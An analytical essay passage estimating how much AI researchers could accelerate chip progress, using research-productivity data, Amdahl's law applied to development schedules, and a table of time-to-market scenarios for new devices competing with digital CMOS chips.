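The history of chip research suggests that adding researchers could speed up progress a great deal. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors found in 2020 that the number of transistors per chip had grown about 35% a year since the early 1970s, while research effort rose 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. In a standard model of research, these rates imply that each doubling of all the research done so far goes with about five doublings of transistor count. With effort growing 6.8% a year, the accumulated research equals about 15 years of work at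 the current level. Ten times as many equally productive AI researchers would add ten years' worth of research in one year, equivalent to seven or eight years of normal progress in this model. If they duplicated so much of each other's work that their useful output only tripled, the gain would be about three years.

### Experiments, factories and faster rivals

Bloom's measure of research effort is based on spending, which pays for laboratories and test wafers as well as people. Ten times as many researchers sharing the same clean rooms would therefore amount to much less than ten times the effort.

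Amdahl's law, which limits how much a computer program gains from speeding up only part of it, also applies to schedules. Suppose a new device needs 12 years to reach mass production, with four spent on thinking, design and analysis and eight on making wafers, testing them and building equipment. The split is only a guess. If AI did the first part ten times faster, the wait would fall to 8.4 years. If it also chose experiments so well that engineers needed half as much physical work, the wait would fall to 4.4 years.

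| Assumption | Years to market | Gain needed for a jump at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 12 | 320 times |
| Thinking ten times faster | 8.4 | 125 times |
| Same, with half the physical work | 4.4 | 44 times |

AI could therefore help most by choosing better experiments, and the main uncertainty is how far it can reduce the number needed. Simulation can rule out many bad manufacturing recipes, but a defect that affects one device in a billion shows up only after a factory has made billions, and slow failures appear only as devices age.

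Money can shorten the wait without AI. Applied Materials is building a shared research center to remove the handoffs between stages, and Futurum Group reports that the goal is to cut the usual 10 to 15 years roughly in half. A rich customer could also pay for a factory before the tests finish and accept the loss if the device fails.

As with software, AI also helps digital chips, and it helps them sooner because they already have reliable design kits and automatic checks. Suppose AI raised their progress from 30% to 60% a year. A device arriving in six years with 66 times today's computation per dollar would still be ten years ahead of the old trend, but it would be only four times better than the digital chips then on sale, instead of 14 times. Customers would have much less reason to rewrite their software for it. Faster progress would also use up the remaining headroom of CMOS sooner,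 in about 11 years if energy efficiency rose 60% a year too. Later challengers would then compete with digital chips whose efficiency had nearly stopped improving.
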